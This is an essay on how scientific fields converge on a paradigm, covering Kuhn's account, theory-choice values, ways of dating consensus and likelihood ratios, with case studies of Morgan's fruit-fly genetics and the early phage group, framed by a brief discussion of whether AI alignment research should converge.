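# How scientific fields have converged on a paradigm, and what evidence should lead alignment researchers to do so

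## What it means for a field to converge on a paradigm

In the philosophy of science, a paradigm is the set of concepts, methods, model solutions and standards that a research community shares and builds on. The word owes this sense to Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science works within one paradigm for long periods and occasionally replaces it, while younger fields have rival schools that still disagree about fundamentals. A field converges when most of its researchers adopt the same material, method or theory. Some fields did this within a few years and prospered, while others agreed early on something they later had to give up. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether their own field should converge yet, and on what, so the difference between these outcomes has practical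 importance for them.

### Kuhn's scheme in the case of light

Kuhn writes that before Newton, no single view of light was generally accepted. One school took light to be particles that bodies give off. Another thought it was a modification of the medium between the body and the eye, and a third explained it partly by something the eye sends out. Each school emphasized the phenomena its own theory explained best, and made ad hoc additions to account for the rest or left them for later. Anyone who wrote a book on optics had to begin from the foundations, and addressed much of it to members of the other schools. A field in this condition is usually called preparadigmatic. Kuhn thought these scientists' work added up to less than it might have, though he did not think they were bad scientists.

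Newton's *Opticks* changed this by teaching that light consists of material corpuscles and by giving later physicists experiments to imitate. An exemplar is a concrete solved problem that researchers copy when they try to solve new ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an exemplar suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to solve them, and sets the standard for judging solutions. So eighteenth-century physicists looked for the pressure that light particles ought to exert on the bodies they strike, which the early wave theorists had never done. Kuhn calls this kind of work normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles that arise from the paradigm without testing the paradigm itself.

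An anomaly is a result that a paradigm should explain but cannot. Scientists ignore most anomalies or explain them away, usually with good reason, since every theory has some. In corpuscular optics, the persistent anomalies involved polarization. Light that has passed through certain crystals behaves differently depending on the orientation of a second crystal in its path. When such anomalies persist and researchers lose confidence that the paradigm will ever explain them, the field is in crisis, and researchers begin to consider rival theories. Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel offered one such rival, the theory that light is a wave, in the early nineteenth century.

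For some years, the wave theory explained polarization no better than the theory it challenged. In Kuhn's account, French resistance collapsed because of a different result. Siméon Poisson, an opponent of the wave theory, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a circular disk must have a bright spot at its centre, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. The philosopher John Worrall has argued that the spot may not have counted for much as confirmation, so this account perhaps overstates its importance. Physics textbooks went on to teach the wave theory until Planck, Einstein and others replaced that paradigm.

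Kuhn softened his account in a 1969 postscript. He now held that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but doesn't have to, and that a new instrument from a neighbouring specialty can cause a crisis. He also conceded that the competing schools of an immature, or preparadigmatic, field have paradigms of their own, though not the kind that identifies solvable puzzles and supplies clues to their solutions.

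### Five values and no formula

*Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (Kuhn) describes five characteristics of a good theory, which should guide scientists in choosing between theories. A good theory is accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with experiment and observation. It is consistent, both with itself and with accepted theories of related matters. It has broad scope, so its consequences extend well beyond the observations it was built to explain. It is simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise look unconnected. And it is fruitful, leading researchers to new phenomena or to relations they had missed.

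Kuhn thought these criteria were indispensable but denied that they mechanically settle which theory to choose. Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the sun there, were about equally accurate until Kepler overhauled the Copernican system more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's was more consistent with the physics of the day, which explained how stones fall and how pumps work and required a stationary earth. Copernicus's was simpler in one sense, because it needed only one circle per planet, against Ptolemy's two, to explain the rough pattern of a planet's motion. But computing where a planet would be on a given night, which was the work astronomers did, was no easier in his system. Accuracy alone can also support both of two rival theories. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of reacting substances. The rival theory, that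 burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, accounted for why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which success mattered more.

The philosopher Samir Okasha makes a stronger version of the point. He treats each value as a voter who ranks the rival theories. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting yields no winner. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem extends the problem to every voting rule that meets certain plausible conditions, and Okasha concludes that the values cannot determine a choice. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* replies by appealing to the subjective judgement that Kuhn had already allowed into the choice. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*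 objects to the word "values" because two people may hold opposite values without either being wrong, so the word suggests that scientists pick their criteria as they please. That objection seems fair for accuracy in particular, which is hardly optional.

If the values leave room for judgement, some researchers will move before others, and Kuhn thought that a field depends on them. Someone who takes up a new paradigm early bets on its promise, often while the old paradigm still solves more problems. If nobody had made that bet on Copernicus, nobody would have done the work that made his system accurate. This is a reason for a few people to go first, but not for the whole field to follow them at once. A field converges prematurely when it does follow at once and shuts down a viable rival before there is evidence against it.

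### Material, method and theory

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, found at least twenty-two senses of it in his book. In the postscript, he divided the broader sense into parts, including shared models, values, exemplars and formulas such as f = ma. A coarser division works better for asking what a field has agreed on.

Researchers can share a material, such as an organism, a substance, an apparatus or a dataset. They can share a method, meaning a procedure for getting results and checking them. Or they can share a theory, a claim about how things are. They can share one of these without sharing the others. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century all worked with combining weights and the law of constant proportion, but disputed, sometimes furiously, whether atoms exist. Students of electricity shared an apparatus, the Leyden jar,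 a glass vessel that stores charge, and Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than any other argument to make his theory their paradigm. They still disagreed about whether electricity is one fluid or two. They soon decided that no experiment could settle the question, and both camps kept using Franklin's results.

The division matters because the three need different justifications. A shared material has to be convenient and make results comparable, but researchers may overlook whatever they can't observe in it. A shared method has to give correct answers in cases where someone can check them independently. A shared theory needs evidence against its rivals, which neither convenience nor a good method provides by itself.

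### How historians date convergence

Kuhn describes a gradual shift in a profession's allegiances, so any single date for convergence is a matter of convention. Historians have three main ways to set one.

The most obvious sign that a field has converged is that its textbooks all teach one theory, since the argument is then presumably over. Yet Kuhn complains that textbook writers hide past disputes by rewriting history as a march towards the present. Chemistry texts, for example, credit Robert Boyle with the definition of an element, although he offered it to argue that elements do not exist. Kuhn also held that textbooks appear only after a revolution. *Pedagogy and Research. Notes for a Historical Epistemology* finds it ironic that Kuhn, who took teaching so seriously, helped to keep historians from looking closely at textbooks, since teaching also shapes what a discipline is. The first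 genetics textbooks gave sharply different accounts of the same nineteenth-century experiments, which suggests that textbooks can take part in a dispute.

Citations may reveal convergence with less reliance on hindsight. Kuhn suggested that a shift in the literature cited might mark a revolution. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, used citations to measure consensus without expert judgement. Their measure builds on modularity, which in its basic form is the share of citations that stay within clusters of papers minus the share expected by chance. With two equal camps, half of all citations would stay within a camp by chance. If 90 per cent do, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and if 55 per cent do, it is 0.05. They found that divisions within the citation network mattered less as consensus formed, in cases such as the findings that smoking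 causes cancer and that coffee does not.

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats a missing citation as disagreement and every citation as friendly, when scientists also cite papers to attack them. Shwed and Bearman defended the method in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* because it had distinguished three kinds of literature: one where answers keep raising new questions (climate change), one that returned to old questions (smoking in the 1950s), and one where researchers kept answering irrelevant outside critics (autism and vaccines). The objection still seems to have force for a small field, where a few hostile citations could make two opposing camps look like one. Historians also can't tell from a citation count whether authors share a theory or only a tool.

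Surveys and the testimony of contemporaries are the most direct evidence of what people believed at the time. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* reports that in April 1967 the magazine described geologists as split between those who found the evidence for drifting continents "formidable" and those who did not yet think it a proof. Textbooks don't capture such divisions. But systematic surveys are scarce for older episodes, and their results depend on who is asked. Kuhn remarks that a profession expels people who cling to an older view and ignores their work thereafter. A survey of the remaining members or a citation count will then show agreement, whether or not anyone answered the dissenters.

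### Evidence that discriminates

We can know when a field converged without knowing whether its researchers had good grounds for converging. Evidence distinguishes between two approaches when it is much more probable if one is right than if the other is. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if the first approach is right by its probability if the second is right. Multiplying the prior odds of the first approach against the second by this ratio gives the odds one should assign after seeing the evidence.

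Suppose, with invented figures, that a French physicist gives the wave theory odds of 1 to 9 against the corpuscular theory. He thinks the bright spot 90 per cent probable if light is a wave and 1 per cent probable if it is a stream of particles. Then

1/9 × (0.90 / 0.01) = 10,

and he should now favour waves by 10 to 1. That mirrors reflect light, by contrast, follows about equally well from both theories. The ratio is close to 1, and his odds stay where they were however many mirrors he inspects. A striking success can be worthless as a reason to converge if the rivals would have had it too.

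Kuhn agreed that scientists always test a paradigm against a competitor, never against nature alone. But he doubted that anyone could compute the probabilities, because no neutral language exists in which to list all the possible theories and tests. His doubt is reasonable, so for historical cases the ratio is more useful for asking the right question than as a quantity to calculate. The ratio also compares only theories that have already been proposed. The bright spot, for example, was strong evidence against Newton's corpuscles, but it did not show that no later theory would replace the wave theory.

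Evidence this clear-cut also rarely appears while scientists are still arguing. Kuhn calls cases like the white spot extremely rare. Foucault's pendulum, which demonstrates that the earth rotates, came long after astronomers had accepted that it does.

### Why the timing matters to AI alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than their overseers. That last condition makes the problem unusual, because overseers may be unable to tell whether a system's work is right. Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic. They disagree about which problems are central, which methods are sound and what would count as a solution. Some look for a mathematical account of agency, while others experiment on existing models. Readers tend to classify a new alignment paper by its author or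 laboratory, whereas in computational complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, they can classify a paper by the kind of result it proves.

If alignment researchers wait to converge, they may accumulate little, as schools that keep reopening the foundations do, while AI developers keep building more capable systems. If they converge too soon, they might settle on a definition of the problem that leaves out the dangerous part, and lose the people who would have noticed. They already disagree about how to weigh these risks, and those who work on interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, dispute whether they already have a paradigm.

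### Limits of arguing from cases

History can inform that decision only so far. Kuhn took all the examples in his 1962 book from physical science, partly, he admitted, because that was what he knew, and critics have asked how much of the pattern results from that choice. In *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?*, Kiasari (2025) finds the claim that a mature science has a single paradigm circular. Kuhn responds to examples of sciences with lasting schools by saying that such schools are rare and their competition ends soon, but he doesn't say what would count as rare or soon. If any field with two paradigms is immature by definition, no counterexample is possible. This objection holds against the strong claim that science requires unity, but it is less of a problem for the weaker claim that shared exemplars let researchers build on one another's work. Kuhn also described how a first paradigm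 turns a group into a profession with its own journals and societies, but he made an exception for medicine, technology and law, which serve an outside social need, as alignment does.

The eight episodes, from fruit-fly genetics to sparse autoencoders, are also a selection of famous cases, which leaves out most fields that never converged and most ideas that died without anyone recording why. The cases can show how a field came to agree and whether the evidence at the time favoured the winner over its rivals, but not how often early convergence succeeds. Hindsight most distorts the judgement about evidence, since a theory that turned out right makes its first supporters look well informed even if they were guessing. Including behaviorism, the acid theory of ulcers and the early victory of symbolic AI gives some protection against this, because the researchers who agreed in those cases had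 to change course, and their reasons for agreeing can be compared with those of researchers who were luckier.

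## Classical genetics and the fruit fly, 1900 to 1930

In 1900, biologists disagreed about whether parents pass on their traits in separate units. By 1930, most general biology textbooks taught that these units, by then called genes, lie in a line along the chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in a cell's nucleus. Thomas Hunt Morgan and three of his students at Columbia University did much of the work that changed biologists' minds, nearly all of it on one species of fruit fly.

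### Two disputes about heredity

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but few people noticed them until three botanists independently obtained the same results around 1900. Morgan's *Heredity and Sex* (1913) explains the main idea with one of Mendel's crosses. Mendel crossed peas that had yellow seeds with peas that had green seeds, and all the offspring had yellow seeds. When these hybrids fertilized themselves, the next generation had three yellow seeds for every green one. In later terms, Mendel's explanation was that a plant has two copies of each hereditary factor and passes on one at random. Yellow masks green, so a seed is green only if it gets two green copies, which happens one time in four.

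In Britain, Karl Pearson and W. F. R. Weldon doubted that Mendel's results revealed much about heredity in general. They and their followers, the biometricians, used statistics to study characters that vary smoothly, such as height. William Bateson led the Mendelians, who worked on characters with sharp alternatives. As in optics before Newton, each school emphasized what it explained best. But smooth variation was poor evidence against Mendel, because height will vary smoothly if many factors each add a little to it. Bateson himself pointed out that height must depend on several factors. R. A. Fisher worked out the mathematics in 1918 and found that Mendelian factors would produce the correlations between relatives that the biometricians had measured.

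The other dispute was about where the factors are. In 1902, Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton each proposed that chromosomes carry them. Chromosomes come in pairs, and each egg or sperm gets one member of each pair, which is how Mendel's factors behave. Many biologists were sceptical, including Morgan, who had trained as an embryologist. In 1909, he complained that Mendelians who could not explain a result with one factor assumed two, or three. Factors also reminded him of preformationism, the abandoned idea that the egg already contains the parts of the adult.

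In 1910, Morgan published a long attack on the chromosome view. Gilbert (1978), in *The Embryological Origins of the Gene Theory*, calls it a full assault on those who looked for the determinants of heredity in the nucleus. Martins, in *The Dissemination of the Chromosome Theory of Mendelian Heredity by Morgan*, describes several of his objections. Morgan asked how chromosomes could make tissues different when all the tissues of a body seem to have the same chromosomes. He also asked what guarantees that paired chromosomes, if they fuse before eggs and sperm form, separate again along the old line. And males of some insects have a Y chromosome while males of others don't, which made it hard to see how chromosomes could determine sex. These objections were reasonable at the time. Cytologists, who study cells under the microscope, could see chromosomes only while a cell was dividing, and weren't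 sure that a chromosome kept its identity between divisions.

### The white-eyed fly

Later in 1910, Morgan found a white-eyed male among his red-eyed flies. He mated it with red-eyed females, and nearly all the offspring had red eyes. When he bred these offspring with each other, white eyes came back, but only in males. He did get some white-eyed females, however, by mating the original male with its red-eyed daughters.

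The X chromosome accounts for the pattern. A female fly has two X chromosomes, and a male has one X and one Y. If the factor for eye colour is on the X and the Y has no copy of it, a son takes his eye colour from the single X he gets from his mother, whereas a daughter has white eyes only if both of her X chromosomes have the white version. The reverse cross, between a white-eyed mother and a red-eyed father, should then produce white-eyed sons and red-eyed daughters, and ordinarily it does. If the eye factor had no connection with sex, sons and daughters would look alike whichever parent had white eyes.

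The cross was good evidence against an eye factor independent of sex, but weaker evidence that chromosomes carry factors. Someone who thought chromosomes were only a visible sign of sex could reply that the eye factor is inherited with whatever makes a fly male or female. Even if one factor is on the X chromosome, others might be elsewhere in the cell. Morgan nevertheless accepted the chromosome theory in 1910 and 1911, though historians disagree about how completely, and some think he did not fully accept it until 1915.

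### Linkage and crossing over

Once Morgan's group had several factors that seemed to be on the X chromosome, they could test whether these were always inherited together. Sutton had regarded chromosomes as indivisible, so factors on the same chromosome should never separate. Around 1906, though, Bateson and his colleagues had found that some characters in sweet peas tended to be inherited together, but not always, which geneticists call partial linkage.

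Morgan published a good example from flies in 1914. He counted the offspring of hybrid females that each had one black, long-winged parent and one grey parent with vestigial (small and useless) wings. Of 3,499 offspring, 1,552 were black and long-winged and 1,315 were grey and vestigial, like the grandparents. The other 632, or about 18 per cent, had new combinations of the traits, 294 with one and 338 with the other. The figure should have been 50 per cent if the two factors were inherited independently, and zero if both lay on the same chromosome and chromosomes were indivisible.

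Morgan explained this with an idea from the Belgian cytologist Frans Janssens, who in 1909 had described paired chromosomes twisting around each other in salamander cells. If the chromosomes sometimes break where they cross and swap pieces, factors on the same chromosome will sometimes separate. Morgan called this exchange crossing over. He added in 1911 that factors farther apart should separate more often, since a break has more room to occur between them.

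Bateson and Reginald Punnett had a rival explanation, the reduplication hypothesis. They proposed that the factors separate early and that cells with the parental combinations then divide more often than cells with new ones, so more eggs and sperm carry the parental combinations. This explains an excess of parental types as well as Morgan's account does. The 18 per cent was therefore evidence against independent factors and against indivisible chromosomes, but it didn't favour Morgan or Bateson over the other.

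Clement (2022), in *Multiple Levels of Heuristic Reasoning Processes in Scientific Model Construction*, draws on Lindley Darden's history of genetics to list two objections that Morgan's side had to Bateson's reduplication hypothesis. Nobody had observed the extra cell divisions it required. Morgan also had more unusual ratios to explain, and the hypothesis needed complicated, ad hoc changes to fit them. The first objection applied to both sides, because nobody had seen chromosomes exchange pieces either. Sturtevant's map shows why the second was better.

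### Sturtevant's map

In 1911, Morgan gave some of the group's data to Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate. Sturtevant realized that if factors separate more often the farther apart they are, the frequency of separation can serve as a measure of distance. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* recounts that he spent most of the night on the problem, neglecting his coursework. *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila* (1913) defined one unit of distance between two factors as a recombination rate of one per cent, where the rate is the number of offspring with new combinations divided by the total number of offspring. If three factors lie on a line in the order A, B, C, the distance from A to C should equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

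Sturtevant explained the method again in *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity* (1915), which he wrote with Morgan and the group's other two students, Calvin Bridges and Hermann Muller. The factors for yellow body and white eyes recombine at a rate of 1 per cent, and those for white and bifid, a wing character, at 5 per cent. Bifid is therefore 6 units from yellow if white lies between them, and 4 if it does not. Yellow and bifid recombine at 6 per cent, the sum of the other two rates, so white is in the middle. Martins objects that these figures are suspiciously neat, and that nobody had published data on bifid. The actual rate for yellow and white was 354 in 32,218, or 1.1 per cent, which is close enough to 1 that the rounding does not affect the method.

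Over long distances, the sums come out wrong. White eyes and bar eyes, another mutant character, recombine at 44 per cent. If one follows a factor that lies between them, the rates for the two shorter stretches are 33 and 22 per cent, which add up to 55. The explanation is that two crossovers sometimes occur in the same egg, one in each stretch. The second crossover puts the outer factors back together, so someone who follows only white and bar would think that nothing had happened. Each such egg counts once in each short stretch and not at all in the long one. If d is the proportion of double crossovers, then

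33 + 22 − 2d = 44,

which makes d equal to 5.5 per cent.

If the two crossovers were independent, the figure would be 0.33 × 0.22, or about 7.3 per cent. Double crossovers are rarer than that because one crossover makes another nearby less likely, an effect geneticists call interference. Sturtevant suspected this in 1913. According to *Genetic Interference*, he found a crossover between yellow and white in 1 egg in 69 when the next stretch of chromosome had no crossover, but in only 1 in 441 when it had one. His numbers were too small to establish the effect, though later work confirmed it.

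Martins complains that the 1915 book called the shortfall a mathematical necessity without offering a way to calculate it. The complaint is only partly fair, because although the group had no formula for calculating the shortfall from distance alone, anyone who followed the middle factor could count the double crossovers. A better criticism is that the equation above is true of any three characters in any set of offspring, however heredity works, so its fit to the data is no evidence that genes lie in a line.

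The evidence for a line came from short distances, where double crossovers almost disappear, and from the requirement that all the factors fit into one order. Sturtevant had six factors but only five positions, because two of the factors never separated. Five positions give ten sets of three, and in each set the pair with the highest recombination rate should be the outer two. If chance decided which position was in the middle of each set, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible patterns, and only 60 of these would fit a line. Real data are much less clean, particularly for distant factors, so the evidence was much weaker than these numbers suggest. But it did favour a line over the reduplication hypothesis as Bateson and Punnett first proposed it, since they gave no reason for the rates of different pairs to fit together.

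William Castle, a geneticist at Harvard, agreed that genes are on chromosomes but argued in 1919 that the shortfalls showed they were not arranged in a line. He turned out to be wrong. *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* compares early map positions on the X chromosome with the genes' known molecular positions and finds an almost perfectly linear relationship, with an r² above 0.99.

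### Eggs with too many chromosomes

Bridges studied exceptions to the rule that a white-eyed mother and a red-eyed father should have only red-eyed daughters and white-eyed sons. In one case, about 5 per cent of the daughters had white eyes like their mothers, and about 5 per cent of the sons had red eyes like their fathers. Bridges proposed in 1913 that the mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, which he called non-disjunction. Some eggs then get both X chromosomes and others neither. An egg with both, fertilized by a sperm with a Y, would become a white-eyed daughter with the chromosomes XXY. An egg with neither, fertilized by a sperm with an X, would become a red-eyed son whose only X came from his father.

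The chromosome theory predicted that the white-eyed daughters would have a Y chromosome, which normal females lack. Anyone could check this with a microscope, and Bridges found that they did. He had no such evidence in 1913, but the 1915 book included a drawing of an XXY female's chromosomes, and he published the full data in 1916. If the eye factor merely went along with sex, there would be no reason to expect an extra chromosome in just these daughters. Of all the evidence the group produced, this had the largest likelihood ratio in favor of the chromosome theory, and it ruled out an explanation that the work on the white-eyed fly had left open.

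### A fly for making maps

*Drosophila melanogaster*, a history of the species' use in research, credits the entomologist Charles Woodworth with first breeding the fruit fly in captivity, at Harvard around 1900. Woodworth recommended it to Castle, whose studies interested Frank Lutz, and Lutz introduced it to Morgan. Morgan wanted an animal that was cheaper than mice and could be kept in a very small laboratory, so nobody chose the fly because it was especially good for mapping genes.

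*Technology in scientific practice* describes the early laboratory flies as full of existing mutations that appeared unpredictably and spoiled the expected ratios. Selective breeding was the only remedy. Robert Kohler, in *Lords of the Fly* (1994), argues that Thomas Hunt Morgan's group built a standard fly by breeding out hidden mutations and favoring mutants that survived well and were easy to recognize, until their crosses gave ratios they could use for mapping. Kohler compares the result to a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns. To map one mutant, the group had to examine thousands of flies, and in doing so they found new mutants to map. By 1915 they had found about a hundred mutants.

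This is normal science in Kuhn's sense, with Sturtevant's map as the exemplar. Newcomers didn't have to settle what a gene was. They could cross a new mutant with flies whose mutations were already mapped and work out where its mutation belonged on the map, and other people could check the answer. Kohler also stresses that Morgan's group sent stocks free to people who asked, and expected them to share their own stocks and plans in return. A new laboratory could thus start with years of other people's work, and its results were comparable with everyone else's. Molecular biologists later agreed on standard viruses for similar reasons.

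All this explains why people joined, but it isn't evidence for the chromosome theory. According to the preface to the 1915 book, every result in it would stand even if chromosomes turned out not to carry the factors. A researcher could make good maps while using the gene only as a bookkeeping device. The standard fly may also have made the theory look better than it was, because the group had bred out much of what disturbed the expected ratios. But nobody could have bred the white-eyed exceptions to have an extra chromosome without knowing beforehand that it mattered.

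### When geneticists accepted the theory

In *How Theories Became Knowledge* (2002), Brush examined when American and British biologists accepted the chromosome theory and what reasons they gave. He found that geneticists had generally accepted it by about 1920 in the United States and by about 1925 in Britain. By 1930, most general textbooks of biology, botany and zoology presented it as established. Papers of the period fit these dates. For example, Detlefsen and Roberts called the link between recombination and distance "the commonly accepted hypothesis" when they published an experiment on crossing over in 1921.

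Brush found that geneticists were mostly influenced more by how much the chromosome theory explained than by its successful predictions of new facts, though those predictions did influence some of them. Many philosophers of science have thought that such predictions are the main reason a theory is accepted. The theory explained Mendel's ratios, sex-linked characters, non-disjunction, and why the fly's factors fall into four linked groups, given that the fly has four pairs of chromosomes. Only three groups were known until *A gene for the fourth chromosome of Drosophila* (Muller, 1914) reported the fourth. Maps with genes marked on them were especially persuasive to biologists who were not geneticists.

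Geneticists may still have been careful enough, because evidence can discriminate between theories whether it arrives before or after them, provided that nobody adjusted the theory to fit it. Sex-linked characters and linkage groups seem to meet this condition reasonably well, because cytologists had, for other reasons, counted the chromosomes and described how they divide. The advantage of a new prediction is that one needn't wonder whether anyone adjusted the theory. For non-disjunction, the two kinds of support are hard to separate, because in explaining odd eye colours Bridges also predicted what the chromosomes would look like.

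Brush was more surprised that geneticists applied the theory to all organisms when it had been confirmed only in the fruit fly. The fly data alone did not justify this, but it was a fairly good gamble because Mendel's ratios held in many plants and animals, most of which had paired chromosomes.

### Bateson's objections

The 1915 book did not persuade Bateson, the best-known geneticist in Britain. In his 1916 review, he complained that it placed more than forty factors on the X chromosome but gave no details about most of them. He could examine only six, and for those he relied on data that Sturtevant had summarized in a 1914 journal article. Nobody had observed chromosomes exchanging pieces. Janssens had seen chromosomes twist in male salamanders, but crossing over in the fruit fly happens only in females. Bateson found this hard to reconcile with the theory and was surprised that the book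 did not discuss it. An anonymous reviewer in *Nature* raised some of the same difficulties.

Martins goes further and argues that the book hid its problems in order to win converts. Its diagrams showed chromosomes more clearly than anyone had seen them, its tables contained ideal numbers, and it left out objections that Morgan himself had made five years earlier. It also suggested that larger chromosomes have more known factors, although the X had the most and was not the largest. Some of this is normal in a book for biologists who were not experts on heredity. But such readers could not have noticed the gaps, and they were also the kind most easily persuaded by the maps.

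The historian William Coleman argued in 1970 that Bateson resisted the chromosome theory because a conservative cast of mind made him distrust material explanations. *William Bateson and the chromosome theory of heredity* (Rushton, 2013) gives more weight to the evidence, arguing that Bateson objected because he thought the experiments did not support the theory's assumptions. In 1916 he wrote that Bridges's non-disjunction paper lifted geneticists onto "something like solid ground". By 1921, when he visited Morgan's laboratory, most of his objections had been answered, and he reluctantly accepted that chromosomes carry the factors. He also hoped for a general theory of heredity and development based on waves and vortices, ideas he borrowed from physics, but he had not found one when he died in 1926.

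Rushton's account seems the more plausible explanation of the years up to 1916, since other scientists who had no vortex theory made the same criticisms. It is less clear that evidence alone explains the next five years. Britain's slower acceptance may be partly due to Bateson's standing, though having a critic who could say exactly what was missing was worth a few years' delay. Direct evidence that chromosomes exchange pieces came only in 1931, from Harriet Creighton and Barbara McClintock in maize and from Curt Stern in flies. By then, most geneticists had believed it for a decade based on breeding experiments.

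### Development left out

Morgan never answered the first of his 1910 objections, which was that chromosomes cannot explain why tissues differ if every tissue has the same ones. The 1915 book said that different regions of the egg must act on the same factors in different ways. This was a sensible guess, but no experiment had shown how it worked. Bateson kept raising the objection, citing variegated plants, whose leaves have more than one colour, and chimeras, plants made of tissues with different heredity.

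Morgan left the problem out of the theory. *100 years of the theory of the gene* (Liu, 2026) quotes his 1926 statement that the theory does not explain how genes are connected with the characters they produce. One can predict which offspring will have white eyes without knowing how an eye becomes white. The restriction was legitimate and probably made the fast progress possible, because the fly group could solve problems about transmission, while nobody could yet solve the problems about development. But it also narrowed the meaning of "heredity", which for many earlier biologists, including Morgan, had included the growth of the embryo. After the 1920s, a geneticist could have a whole career without studying embryos.

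Whether Morgan wanted to separate genetics from embryology is disputed. *Thomas Hunt Morgan and the invisible gene* notes that his contemporaries and many historians thought he had done so, while others find embryological questions throughout his work. The paper stresses that he avoided taking a position on what a gene physically is. The standard fly also influenced what researchers looked for. According to *Technology in scientific practice*, Morgan's group was used to treating each mutant fly as representing one changed gene, so when Muller exposed flies to X-rays in the 1920s, he looked for changes in single genes and gave less attention to other effects the rays might have.

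None of this made the chromosome theory wrong, since it included no claim about development that later work could refute. But embryologists had to wait a long time for genetics to be of much use to them. In the 1980s, largely by studying mutant fruit flies, biologists identified the *Hox* genes, which help determine which body part forms where.

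## Early molecular biology, 1940 to 1961

In 1940, geneticists agreed that genes lie on chromosomes, but nobody knew what genes were made of or how cells copied them. By 1961, biologists knew that genes are made of DNA, had good evidence about how cells copy it, and had started to decipher the code by which it specifies proteins. Many of them had agreed on which organisms to study long before they agreed that genes are made of DNA.

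### Seven viruses and one bacterium

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. About half an hour after one particle infects a cell, the cell bursts and releases some 200 new particles. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had moved into biology, hoped to learn how living things reproduce by studying this process. In 1940 he met Salvador Luria, an Italian biologist who also worked on phage, and Alfred Hershey joined them in 1943. Historians refer to these three and their recruits as the phage group.

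One can count phages by spreading them on a dish of bacteria. Each particle should leave a clear spot, called a plaque, where its descendants have killed the cells. But biologists didn't agree that this worked. In 1933, Georges Dreyer and Margaret Campbell-Renton reported that the number of plaques depended in a complicated way on how far they had diluted the phage. In 1939, Delbrück and Emory Ellis found that the number was proportional to the phage concentration, as it should be if each plaque comes from one particle. The two pairs had used different phages, bacteria and techniques, so nobody could tell whether one pair had made a mistake or each was right about its own phage.

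According to the National Academies Press memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, most workers before 1944 used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, which made it almost impossible to build up comparable results. That year Delbrück negotiated what the group called the phage treaty, under which members would concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that all infect strain B of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. If two laboratories then got different numbers of new particles per cell from T2, they could look for an error or a difference in conditions, because they knew the virus was the same. They could also combine one researcher's electron microscope findings on T2 with another's findings from its mutants. Fly geneticists already had these advantages because they shared standard stocks.

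The choice of phages did have a drawback. T1 to T7 all kill the cells they infect, but some other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium for many generations, a condition called lysogeny. Delbrück doubted for years that lysogeny was real, and people who worked only on the seven phages were unlikely to find out that he was wrong. André Lwoff, who had never taken the group's course, took up the question in Paris around 1949 and used a different bacterium to show that lysogeny exists.

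### The Cold Spring Harbor course

In 1945, Delbrück taught the first of 26 annual summer courses on phage at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. More than 400 people took the course, including the physicist Leo Szilard in 1947, and as a result people in different laboratories had learned to do the same experiments in the same way. Of the roughly 130 who took one of the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists, though those who signed up were presumably interested already, so this doesn't show how many the course converted. Engineering and Science's *Delbruck*, an article on his 1969 Nobel Prize, reports that nobody counted as a phage biologist without having taken the course. The phage group's first separate meeting,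 in 1947, attracted eight people, and by 1969 hundreds came every year.

The members had not agreed on a theory. Delbrück had become interested in biology because the physicist Niels Bohr speculated that ideas from quantum mechanics might apply to it. He thought phage might reveal radically new principles, as atoms had. Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944) described Delbrück's early ideas about the gene and brought several physicists into the field. Until 1953, about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology. The new principles never appeared, and according to *Engineering and Science*, conventional processes explained molecular genetics. This did the group little harm, because someone who shared none of Delbrück's hopes could still count plaques and check another person's count.

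The members also had no common view of what genes are made of. *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene* (Stegenga, 2011) quotes several of them from a 1946 symposium at Cold Spring Harbor. Hershey spoke of a "transmission of genetic material" in bacteria without naming the material. Another member called the genetic material a nucleoprotein, which is DNA or RNA combined with protein.

### Why DNA seemed too simple

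Chromosomes contain both DNA and protein. DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, each containing one of four bases: adenine, thymine, guanine or cytosine. In the early twentieth century, Hermann Steudel proposed the tetranucleotide hypothesis, which Phoebus Levene then developed (Ciurea, Glavan and colleagues, 2024, *Celebrating 70 years of DNA discovery*). According to this hypothesis, DNA consists of identical blocks, each containing one of each base. Many chemists at first thought that the whole molecule was one such block. By the early 1940s they knew that it was far longer, but still believed that the four bases repeated in a regular order.

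A stretch of ten DNA bases can have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences if any base can occupy any position, but only four, one for each starting base, if the four bases repeat in a fixed order. If the order were fixed, DNA would be the same in every species, as starch is, and could hardly make one gene differ from another. Proteins, which have about twenty kinds of unit, do differ. So most biologists assumed that the protein in chromosomes carried heredity and that the DNA had some structural or physiological role.

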